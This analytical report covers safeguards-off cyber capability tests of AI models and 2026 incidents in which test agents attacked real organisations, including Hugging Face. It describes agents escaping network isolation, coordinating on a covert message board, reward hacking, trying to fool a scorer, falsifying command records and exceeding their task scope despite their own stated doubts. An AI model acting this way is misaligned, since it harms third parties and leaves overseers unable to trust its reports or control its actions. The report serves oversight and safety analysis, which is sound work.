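# Testing AI models with safeguards off: commercial incentives, conflicts of interest in company self-governance, and adequate compensating controls

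## Safeguards, capability tests and company safety policies

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, add safeguards to prevent harm. They also test how much harm a model could do. For some of those tests they remove some of the safeguards, because a refusal does not show whether the model could have done the task. This practice drew wide public attention in July 2026, when OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

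A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from doing harm or limits the harm. Some official texts use the word more narrowly. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), uses it only for technical measures that keep users from getting a model to provide harmful information or take harmful actions. That definition addresses deliberate misuse. In the July test, nobody asked for an attack on Hugging Face, and the main protection left was the isolation of the test machines, which the narrow definition does not cover.

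### The layers around a model

Developers layer safeguards so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this defence in depth and says developers combine measures during training, at release and afterwards. Six layers matter when testing a model.

Refusals are trained into the model itself, so that it declines, for example, to write working attack code against a hospital's server. Developers can weaken these refusals for a test. In its first public account of the July incident, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models ran with reduced cyber refusals. A model still in development may have little to weaken because, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out, it may not have finished its safety training.

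A safety classifier is a separate model that reads requests or outputs and blocks the dangerous ones, so a user who asks for attack code doesn't get it, even if the main model would have written it. OpenAI runs such classifiers on its standard products. OpenAI said in its technical report on the incident that these classifiers would have flagged the high-risk answers in the July test as unsafe.

The third layer is the system prompt together with the harness. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before any request, for example to stay inside one project folder. The harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and memory during a task. It can also include checks. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, a second model can review any command that needs special permissions before the command runs. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily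 a model attacked systems outside its assigned task, first with the light, generic prompts that its researchers use and then with the Codex harness and prompt. In preliminary experiments, the Codex setup could reduce this tendency to less than one per cent of its level with the generic prompts. The figure is OpenAI's own, and the typical reduction may be much smaller.

Monitoring systems track a model's actions and raise alerts. In September 2026, a model in training reached the live internet through a mistake in the set-up of DNS, the internet's address directory. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

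Containment means technical limits on what a model under test can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three nested limits: a sandbox that restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine that separates the work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

The last layer is human authority to stop a run, which requires both a tool and a rule. OpenAI's tool is a central service called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job must get permission from this service each time it needs output from a model, and that the output ends within 35 seconds of a stop order. If the service itself fails, it denies all requests. A rule is also needed because the tool does little good if the person who can use it must first persuade the team running the test. OpenAI now expects teams that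 receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### Which layers can change a score

A test score records what the model delivered on a set of tasks. Some safeguards can change the score because they can block or alter the model's answers, while others have no effect on the answers.

| Safeguard | Effect on the score | Where the line blurs |
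|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Lower it, since a declined task counts as a failure | A prototype may have few refusals to begin with |
| Safety classifiers | Lower it, since a blocked answer earns no points | A classifier that only records and never blocks is a form of monitoring |
| System prompt and harness | Lower or raise it: caution rules out some methods, good tools help | Testers can often keep a rule on staying in bounds and still supply every tool |
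| Monitoring | None, as long as it only raises alarms | A monitor that blocks actions works like a classifier |
| Containment | None, if everything the task needs is inside | A task that needs the internet cannot run fully offline |
| Authority to stop | None, unless someone uses it | A halted run gives an incomplete score |

The first three are score-changing safeguards and the last three are non-score-changing safeguards. Wanting to know a model's full ability gives a company a reason to remove or reduce the first group, but not the second. If monitoring or containment was thin during a test, the reason must be cost, speed, convenience, or a failure to foresee the danger.

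Containment also protects the validity of test scores. Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way that the test's designers did not intend, such as finding the answers online or deleting the checks that a program would fail. A model that reaches the internet and copies the solutions may score well without having the ability that the test is meant to measure. For this reason, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to disable internet access where a task does not need it, isolate the environment carefully and scan the records for cheating.

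However, the same guide warns that a model may behave differently when something in its input suggests a test. Monitoring that the model can see might give such a hint and change the result. Testers can address this by hiding the monitor from the model, without switching it off.

The two groups can also partly substitute for each other. OpenAI says it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain how the model will behave. By the same reasoning, a test without refusals and classifiers needs more containment than the finished product.

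### What a capability test measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. The July test used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as distinct from what it will do for an ordinary user. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks with no safeguards, and 4 as a finished product with refusals and classifiers in place. The lower score describes what a customer gets, while the higher one is closer to what someone could get by stealing a copy of the model or finding a way around the protections. The company can use the higher score to judge how strong those protections have to be. A safeguards-off run is a capability evaluation in which the company removes or reduces some safeguards of the public product. The name is a little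 too broad, since a company can turn off the classifiers and still block the model's network access.

Removing refusals is one part of elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability in a test. Other parts include better prompts, more tools and more computing time. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, which is a serious error when the ability is dangerous. Testers can also overstate what a model can do if they tune their prompts on the same questions they later report, which a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ranks among the most common and consequential mistakes. According to the network, elicitation need not always aim at the upper limit, because the right level depends on the purpose of the test. Testers should record whether safeguards were on or off and justify the choice by that purpose.

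A board member or regulator could hold a company to that last rule, but the guide is addressed to outside evaluators. It also leaves tests of agents (models that act through tools over many steps) largely to other documents, although it says many of its practices should carry over. ExploitGym is an agent test. In early 2026, the US standards body NIST described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on a draft. A company that explains its test conditions badly may therefore not be breaking any settled standard.

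The purpose of a test can be hard to determine because one score can serve two decisions. Safety staff need it to decide how dangerous the model is and what protection it requires, while sales staff can use it to show that the model beats a rival's. These uses overlap especially closely in cybersecurity, since a model that finds weaknesses for an attacker also finds them for a defender who will pay. OpenAI disclosed the July incident in a post that also encouraged defenders to apply for access to its cyber-capable models. The post shows that OpenAI offers the ability it was measuring, but not that it ran the test in order to sell. OpenAI says it needed to estimate the models' maximal ability.

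### Who writes the rules and who applies them

A safety framework is a company's published policy on what it will do when its models reach dangerous levels of capability. The framework requires stronger safeguards at each of these levels, which are called capability thresholds. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk from a model at the High threshold before releasing it to customers. At the Critical threshold, it must also do so during development, whether or not it plans a release.

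Other companies have similar documents, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared features include conditions for halting development, some form of oversight, a procedure for updating the policy, and a commitment to test in a way that does not underestimate a model's capabilities. Meeting that last commitment can mean testing a model with its safeguards off, so a company should not be faulted merely for running such a test.

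OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. OpenAI can also change the Preparedness Framework, the policy they all apply. On 18 August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a revision was under way. A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers legal duties such as those under the EU's AI Act, but the Preparedness Framework remains the company's own approach to the most serious risks.

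This is self-governance because the company writes the safety framework, runs the tests, interprets the results and decides what follows. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, classifies the voluntary commitments of frontier laboratories as self-governance and calls them the mechanism that operates in practice for the most capable systems. Rost acknowledges that his scores for how well the arrangement works are one analyst's judgement. The classification is better supported, because the laboratories designed these commitments themselves.

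One advantage of self-governance is that the people who know the model best make the decision. It also creates a conflict of interest, because whoever judges the risk gains from one particular judgement. This conflict comes from their position, however careful and well-intentioned they are. A judge who owns shares in one of the parties steps aside from the case without anyone having to show that she would have ruled unfairly. Executives who are responsible for a launch date and also judge the risk of a test are in a comparable position.

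The most profitable test result is not always obvious. A high score for dangerous capabilities can help sell a model, but it can also push the model over a threshold that brings delay and expensive safeguards. A company could be tempted to test too weakly to stay below the threshold, or too recklessly to get a score that helps sales.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that assess themselves, given how self-assessment has turned out in other industries. They want independent auditors with access to confidential information. The definition of a conflict of interest is broad enough to cover some of them too, since several work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which stand to gain if outside assessment becomes normal. That does not make their argument wrong. All three organisations are among the four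 that signed assessment agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a company with access to its models, data or staff.

Compensating controls are meant to keep a test safe while it runs, which outside scrutiny does not do by itself. A compensating control replaces a removed safeguard and must give comparable protection, in line with the definition of *compensating controls* in the US government's NIST security glossary.

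### Questions for judging a safeguards-off run

Anyone who must judge such a run, whether from a seat on the board or from outside the company, has to answer these questions:

1. What did the company switch off, what did it leave on, and what did the models then do?
2. Which of the removed safeguards would have changed the score, and did the purpose of the test require their removal?
3. What did the company stand to gain from the score?
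4. Could anyone have refused the run under the company's own rules, and would the refusal have held?
5. Which controls took the place of the missing safeguards, and did they give comparable protection?
6. How did the company publish the score, and did it earn anything by having removed safeguards?
7. Who outside the company checked all this, and who chose and paid them?
8. What do law and liability add where the company's own rules fall short?

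## What happened in the safeguards-off tests of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI gave its agents hacking exercises in a closed environment, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face instead. Within about two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute each reported that models in their own cyber tests had targeted real people or organisations. Safety classifiers were off in all three cases. The OpenAI record suggests that decisions staff made in the weeks before the attack contributed as much as the missing classifiers did.

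### The models and the test conditions

Two OpenAI models took part in the intrusion. One, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already a commercial product. The other was a research model of similar size that only a small number of OpenAI staff used. OpenAI had trained the research model to keep working on hard problems and to collaborate with other agents. Each agent in the test was one running copy of a model.

The research model powered about 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5 per cent, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

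OpenAI had switched off its product classifiers and reduced, but not removed, the models' cyber refusals. Neither model was "helpful-only", meaning built to comply with any request. The tests also ran without the public products' system prompts and without the second model that reviews risky commands in Codex. The sandbox remained, along with a network boundary that gave the agents no direct internet access and a security tool that monitored the infrastructure for signs of intrusion.

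The tests also lacked chain-of-thought monitoring, the automated reading of the text in which a model works through a problem. OpenAI already used this monitoring, but mainly on its staff's everyday coding with AI and much less on research runs.

OpenAI says it was estimating maximum capability so that it could design suitable safeguards before a release. That is a reason to test without classifiers and refusals, but not without chain-of-thought monitoring, which need not affect the score. OpenAI explains the lack of monitoring only by saying that its earlier monitoring work had focused elsewhere.

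OpenAI also gave some agents far more reasoning tokens, the units of text a model can use for thinking, than any customer can get. This is an ordinary way to find the upper limit of what a model can do. The extra tokens also let the agents work longer, and OpenAI later found that the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and contact other agents.

### Six weeks of warnings

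The problems began in training, before the ExploitGym runs. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using online files without internet access. The agent tried to reach the files by breaking through a shared internal service, but failed. Within days, other agents were leaving notes for one another in the same service, and the notes grew into an improvised message board. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet.

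Around that date, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board, as well as cases of disallowed internet access. This is the earliest warning that OpenAI's staff are known to have noticed. OpenAI's technical report does not describe what the team did next. It does state that in early July, nearly six weeks later, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' messages meant.

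On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the shared service. A day later, the security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network, and this time the warning reached the right people. Responders correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the service both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not have to stop.

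OpenAI doesn't explain why they would say that. Perhaps an alert about hacking looks less alarming when it comes from a test of hacking, since the agents are meant to attack something. A responder then has to judge whether they are attacking the right target, and a tired or junior responder may assume that they are. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule for severe alerts makes a pause the default instead. Under such a rule, the responders' own findings would have required a pause on 27 June.

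The run continued for another week. Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the shared service and took it down. Responders investigated again and found that agents had gained administrator access to it. On 5 and 6 July, the responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known weak points, started a clean copy and reported the flaw to the software's maker.

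On 7 July, OpenAI let its cyber evaluations resume. This was the most consequential of the decisions, because by then the company knew that its agents had taken over part of its research infrastructure. The responders had repaired the flaw the agents used, but they had not established why the agents behaved this way, and the agents could still reach the shared service. According to Wijk and colleagues, after the restart researchers launched at least tens of thousands of agents in parallel, many of which ran for days.

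Agents were back on the public internet just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, about three hours after the earliest runs the investigators examined. Over the following days they got past the network isolation and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of the company's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

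### Detection and disclosure

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI was still running ExploitGym the next day when it contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised another alert, this time for agents misusing accounts inside OpenAI's infrastructure. These agents ran on another internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's next product, Astra. Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part on 21 July.

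OpenAI took longer to shut everything down. It reported that all work with the research model's family had stopped by 23 July, and on 25 July it ended training and use of the model and its derivatives. Four days later it found one more version still running. A company that cannot list every running copy of a model will struggle to carry out an order to stop it.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. That is a mild description, since staff saw the internet access in May, identified the source of the scanning in June and found the compromised service in July, all before the attack on Hugging Face.

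### What OpenAI's own figures can support

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed its data and found that no model in its tests had ever correctly answered 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These tasks make up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents that looked for another way to succeed were evidently those stuck on unsolvable or very hard tasks. This may be partly because an agent that cannot finish has more time to explore. Either way, testers can address the problem, because they control whether tasks are broken and how large the budgets are.

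Wijk and colleagues note that the benchmark's creators put the share of impossible tasks higher, at roughly 30 to 40 per cent. If that estimate is right, models must have earned credit on some tasks without using the specified weakness. OpenAI's scorer would not have detected this, because it did not check how an agent obtained its answer.

OpenAI reported a preliminary finding that its product harness and system prompt could cut attacks on outside systems more than 100-fold. This finding is harder to use, because the report attributes the drop to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the Codex harness in another. The report also doesn't give the prompt's effect on the ExploitGym score, which is needed to judge whether the prompt had to be removed for the test. Still, if even a small part of the effect is real, an instruction to stay within bounds would have been a very easy protection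 to include.

OpenAI says that the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI has improved its detection of these behaviours since the incident, so the claim benefits from hindsight. Alerts also help only if people act on them, and the breach still happened two weeks after the alert on 27 June.

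### How the agents behaved

Wijk and colleagues studied about 1,300 transcripts, which record what each agent wrote and did. They also had a copy of the main message board used from 8 July. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack gathered pace, over 90 per cent took part, some only briefly.

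The agents reached Hugging Face less directly than OpenAI's first account suggested. To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent must retrieve a "flag", a secret string meant to prove that it has broken into the target. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a way to work out flags without breaking in. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and inferred from it that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by a shortcut. Much of what they did later was meant to fool this supposed check.

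OpenAI wrote on 21 July that the models had gone to Hugging Face for test solutions, but the investigators conclude that most agents were looking for information about the scorer. In an automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour, about 60 were mainly looking for this information and about 30 were mainly after solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not check these classifications closely, and the two motives overlap. Either way, the agents were reward hacking. This was unnecessary because the transcript check did not exist, so an agent could have received full marks by submitting its flag.

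The instructions clearly limited each agent to the weakness named in its task. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, and some raised ethical doubts, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which an agent did.

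Agents also tampered with the evidence, falsifying the record of at least one command in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, and the reasoning behind them concerned the automated scorer, not human reviewers. Even at this scale, the finding is uncomfortable for anyone who relies on such records after an incident.

The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to do most of the reading. They acknowledge this as a weakness. They caught the model making errors and sometimes adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was describing. They saw no sign that it lied, but say they might not have noticed. The broad numbers deserve more confidence than the findings about motive, because they rest on message counts and transcript searches as well as the model's judgement.

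Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to assess whether the missing safeguards caused the incident, but they think the cyber classifiers would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions. That makes removing the classifiers part of the cause. It cannot be the whole cause, because the same behaviour had appeared in May on a spreadsheet task, and removing classifiers does not open a network. The containment also had to fail, and staff had to let the runs continue after seeing it fail.

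### The Anthropic and UK government tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own past test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents across six of those runs, the earliest in April. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its incident in late July, days after OpenAI's disclosure. The incidents happened under different test conditions, and the differences matter for explaining what caused them.

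| Tester | Safeguards off | How the agents got online | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Classifiers, product system prompts and command review; refusals reduced | They broke through the network isolation | Removal and failed containment |
| Anthropic | Classifiers and the usual misuse monitoring; safety training still in place | A misconfiguration left access open | Removal and misconfiguration |
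| AISI | Classifiers on the two models involved | The testers allowed it | Removal combined with deliberate internet access |

In Anthropic's tests, the prompt incorrectly described the test environment as a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and neither noticed. The models therefore had some reason to treat the real systems they came across as part of the exercise.

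The models differed in how long they kept attacking real systems. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised in its reasoning in every run that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. It had noted in its reasoning that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was on a staged one. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped once it worked out that the target was real.

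Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. The false prompt supports that view for much of what happened, but the view fits less well with the four Opus 4.7 runs, where the model continued after recognising the truth.

Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, so removing them contributed to the incidents, as did the misconfiguration. But only some of what it removed affected the measurement. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and this could have been done without changing any score. Without such monitoring, the earliest incidents went unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything either.

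AISI's case involved no such mistake about the network, because internet access was a deliberate part of the set-up, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran 122 tests across seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had also deliberately switched off the classifiers on both models that later misbehaved.

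In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm, according to its technical paper, quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026). AISI contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. The testers had chosen to run the models without classifiers and with an open internet connection, so the only protection against such actions was the models' own restraint and the attention of the staff. They made that choice after the OpenAI disclosure had shown what agents might do with an internet connection.

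### Motive

The agents in the July runs were trying to get a passing score. Their behaviour is not evidence that OpenAI was trying to get a score it could advertise.

OpenAI traces the agents' behaviour to training, which had sometimes rewarded cheating by accident. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found the hidden original, copied it and received the reward. Cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the research model. But some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their chances on their own task, because the results would help other agents get past the scorer.

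A stolen answer is useless for OpenAI's stated purpose, though it could inflate a published result. A scorer that ignores how agents got their answers would accept stolen ones, which would distort a safety measurement just as badly as a published result. Carelessness therefore explains such a scorer at least as well as a wish for high scores does.

Neither of OpenAI's two accounts connects the July runs to a score it had published or planned to publish. Several details fit its explanation. OpenAI calls the test routine and says it runs such tests on internal models as well as products. It also says the model behind most of the attack was never meant for release, and a high score for a model nobody can buy has limited marketing value. AISI, which has no model to sell, also switched off classifiers to test cyber ability, so the practice doesn't require a commercial motive.

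Other facts keep the question open. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale while OpenAI tested it. OpenAI first described the research model as "pre-release", and did not say until a week later that it was a prototype it had never intended to release. The model in the 19 July run belonged to the same family as a coming product. The account of the test's purpose also comes from OpenAI itself. Wijk and colleagues agreed to answer seven questions about the agents and the benchmark, but none about why OpenAI ran the test or what it planned to do with the results.

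The accounts of the incident offer no documentary support for the charge that OpenAI removed safeguards to raise a published score, though nobody independent has tested it. There is somewhat better evidence of a commercial interest in keeping research moving. OpenAI says that its earlier network controls balanced security against usefulness, and that the strict ones it imposed after the attack came "at the cost of research velocity". Strict controls would also have slowed research on 27 June and 7 July, but OpenAI has not said whether this influenced either decision. The internal request for the July runs would show what the score was for, and the record of the 7 July approval would show whether anyone argued for waiting.

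## Deciding which safeguards have to come off

There are good reasons to test a dangerous ability without some of a model's safeguards, but they do not apply to every safeguard. Anyone who approves or reviews such a test has to check how each safeguard affects the measurement.

### The case for removing safeguards

A model that refuses to write an exploit (code that turns a software flaw into a working attack) scores zero, the same as if it had tried and failed. The tester therefore cannot tell from the score whether the model is cautious or weak, and a cautious model could still be useful to an attacker if its refusals were bypassed.

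Attackers can get around a model's safeguards. A classifier runs separately from the model on the company's servers, so a thief who copies the model can run it without the classifier. The copy still has the model's refusals, but the thief can weaken them with further training.

Some legitimate customers also get a model without its classifiers, and a score with the classifiers on would not describe what they can do with it. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that switch off the classifiers for approved security researchers, and *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) used both. Hugging Face's experience in July shows why defenders want this access. Its staff asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff then used an openly available model on their own machines (Willison,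 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

The strongest reason to remove safeguards is to test whether a model has reached a capability threshold. A company runs these tests partly to find out whether the model needs classifiers and how strong they must be. If the classifiers are on during the test, they lower the score, so the result doesn't show whether the model needs them. The company needs an estimate near the upper end of the model's ability because an overestimate leads it to spend too much on protection, while an underestimate exposes other people to harm.

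In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, a report from Anthropic, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) argue that misjudging a model's abilities has worse consequences as those abilities grow. Testing the model also becomes more dangerous. A safeguards-off run is most informative for a model that might be over a threshold, and such a model is also the most likely to break out, which is a reason to remove as few safeguards as possible and to strengthen containment. A company that can't contain the model can instead skip the test and treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

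### What official guidance asks for

The most detailed official text is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to comply with part of the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces, applies to providers of the most advanced models.

Companies that sign it agree to test with state-of-the-art elicitation and to minimise both under-elicitation (bringing out less than the model can do) and sandbagging (the model deliberately performing below its ability). The suggested methods include more computing time, better tools, further training and better prompts. At a minimum, testers must match the skill of the attackers they are worried about, and the tools and software of the planned product. The chapter sets no upper limit, so each company still has to decide when it has tried hard enough.

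Under the Code, both internal and outside evaluation teams should get, as appropriate, access to the model version "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented". They should also get the engineering support to find refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. A separate provision requires companies to test how well their safeguards withstand deliberate attack. A signatory therefore needs at least two measurements, one of the model with few safeguards and one of the safeguards themselves.

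None of this requires weaker containment, because the access clause covers versions of the model, not the network around it. The clause also requires companies to take security measures that match the extra access. But it refers to risks to the model's security, such as theft, and does not plainly cover a model that attacks someone else.

Monitoring is harder when an outsider runs the test. To protect the integrity of outside evaluations, signatories agree not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of those runs without the evaluators' express permission. It is better to get that permission in the contract, or have the evaluators run the monitor themselves, than to treat the restriction as a reason to leave the test unmonitored.

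The Code also provides limited justification for testing prototypes. It requires the full procedure before a company places a model on the EU market and again after certain later changes. Between those points, it allows lighter tests that need not follow the elicitation rules. The Code therefore probably did not require a maximal test of OpenAI's research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, but it did not forbid one.

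The UK's AISI runs cyber tests without classifiers, as its July incident showed. In the United States, NIST, which includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has published an analysis of how models cheat in tests. It counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no explicit rule. The analysis doesn't cover which safeguards testers may remove, but it gives them another reason to keep containment in place, since a test that lets models cheat penalises the ones that follow the instructions.

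### ExploitGym and its scores

ExploitGym shows how removing a safeguard can affect a model's score. Researchers at UC Berkeley, UC Santa Barbara, Arizona State University and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy designed it. Co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on the design, arranged access to models and helped run some of the experiments.

Each of the 898 tasks starts from a real flaw that the software's maintainers have since fixed. Of these flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 are in V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome) and 193 are in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to turn the flaw into an attack that runs unauthorized code.

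In one case, GPT-5.4 began with a five-line program that caused only a harmless error in the normal version of V8. It found a way to use the same flaw to read memory that should have been out of reach. From this it worked out where system functions were stored, then ran the protected program that reveals the flag.

An attempt counts as a success only if the AI agent captures the flag by using the assigned flaw. A second agent reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the first one used that flaw. The results below come from runs without the companies' safety filters.

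| Model | Successes | Flags by any route | Successes with the target's defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

The defences in the last column are ordinary protections in the target software, such as placing code at random addresses in memory, not AI safeguards. Wang and colleagues switched them off for the main results, then repeated the successful tasks with them on. The main results therefore overstate how often these models could break into well-defended software.

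The scoring rule also affects the results. If testers counted every flag, GPT-5.5 would score 210 instead of 120, and Mythos Preview's lead over it would shrink from 31 per cent to 8 per cent. OpenAI's scorer in July did not check how agents obtained their flags, so its results may not be comparable with the published ones.

The comparison between companies has other weaknesses. Cheng and colleagues disclose that Anthropic ran the trials of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself. Only a Claude judge assessed those runs, while a Claude judge and a GPT judge both assessed the others. Human experts checked 58 cases and found that the Claude judge had made two errors, both in the agent's favour. Mythos Preview also had an extra file of instructions, although Cheng and colleagues write that all models ran with identical prompts. These weaknesses could not explain a gap as large as 157 to 15, but they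 are a reason for caution about the smaller gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Wang and colleagues got these scores while restricting the agents' network access to a proxy, which let them install software packages and fetch the tools needed to build V8 but blocked every other outside address. This set-up may not contain a stronger model, since OpenAI's agents escaped through a service that was also meant to supply software packages. Still, the highest published scores came from runs with the filters off and containment on.

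### Why Claude Opus 4.7 scored below its predecessor

Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6 but solved fewer than half as many tasks. The published evidence doesn't suggest that it refused more often, although the companies' access programmes remove the filters and leave trained refusals in place. Wang and colleagues counted 36 refusals by GPT-5.4 and 23 by GLM-5.1, and report none by Opus 4.7.

The testers found that Opus 4.7 often stopped early because it had concluded that the flaw could not be exploited. It spent an average of 14 minutes on a task, compared with 67 minutes for Opus 4.6, and made about a fifth as many calls to the model. Because Opus 4.7 tended to stop early, the testers had also set it to a lower reasoning effort than Opus 4.6.

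The low score therefore probably reflects weak elicitation more than refusals, though the model may have been avoiding the tasks without openly refusing. Removing a safeguard would not have solved the problem of early stopping, which has a simple remedy. In one version of ExploitBench, another test of exploit writing, the harness prompts a model that stops too soon to use the rest of its budget.

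### How much each safeguard changes a score

Companies rarely publish scores for the same model with and without its safeguards. GPT-5.5's results on ExploitGym are an exception. The model solved 120 tasks with OpenAI's filters off. Wang and colleagues report that, with the default filters on, OpenAI's system blocked every attempt. It blocked 88 per cent of them before the agent had used any tools, and in the rest the agent got no further than exploring the target.

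This is as large an effect as a safeguard can have, and it justifies turning classifiers off to measure ability. It is weaker evidence of how well they protect the public, because the testers used ordinary prompts and did not try to disguise their requests, whereas an attacker would.

Trained refusals seem to matter much less, at least for the one strong model with a published refusal count. GPT-5.4 refused 36 of 898 tasks (4 per cent) and solved 54, or about 6 per cent of those it attempted. If the refused tasks were about as hard as the rest, removing its refusals would have added roughly two successes. Even if it had solved all 36, its total would have been 90.

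OpenAI also reduced its models' cyber refusals for the July runs, but the published ExploitGym scores show that a model can do very well with its trained refusals in place. A newer model might refuse far more often than GPT-5.4 did, so a count of the tasks that OpenAI's models refused before the change would help show whether it was needed.

Containment can also lower a score by preventing cheating, which makes the score more accurate. NIST describes how Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, found them looking up test answers online. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, where many of the answers were, performance fell by about 15 per cent.

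### Choosing what to remove

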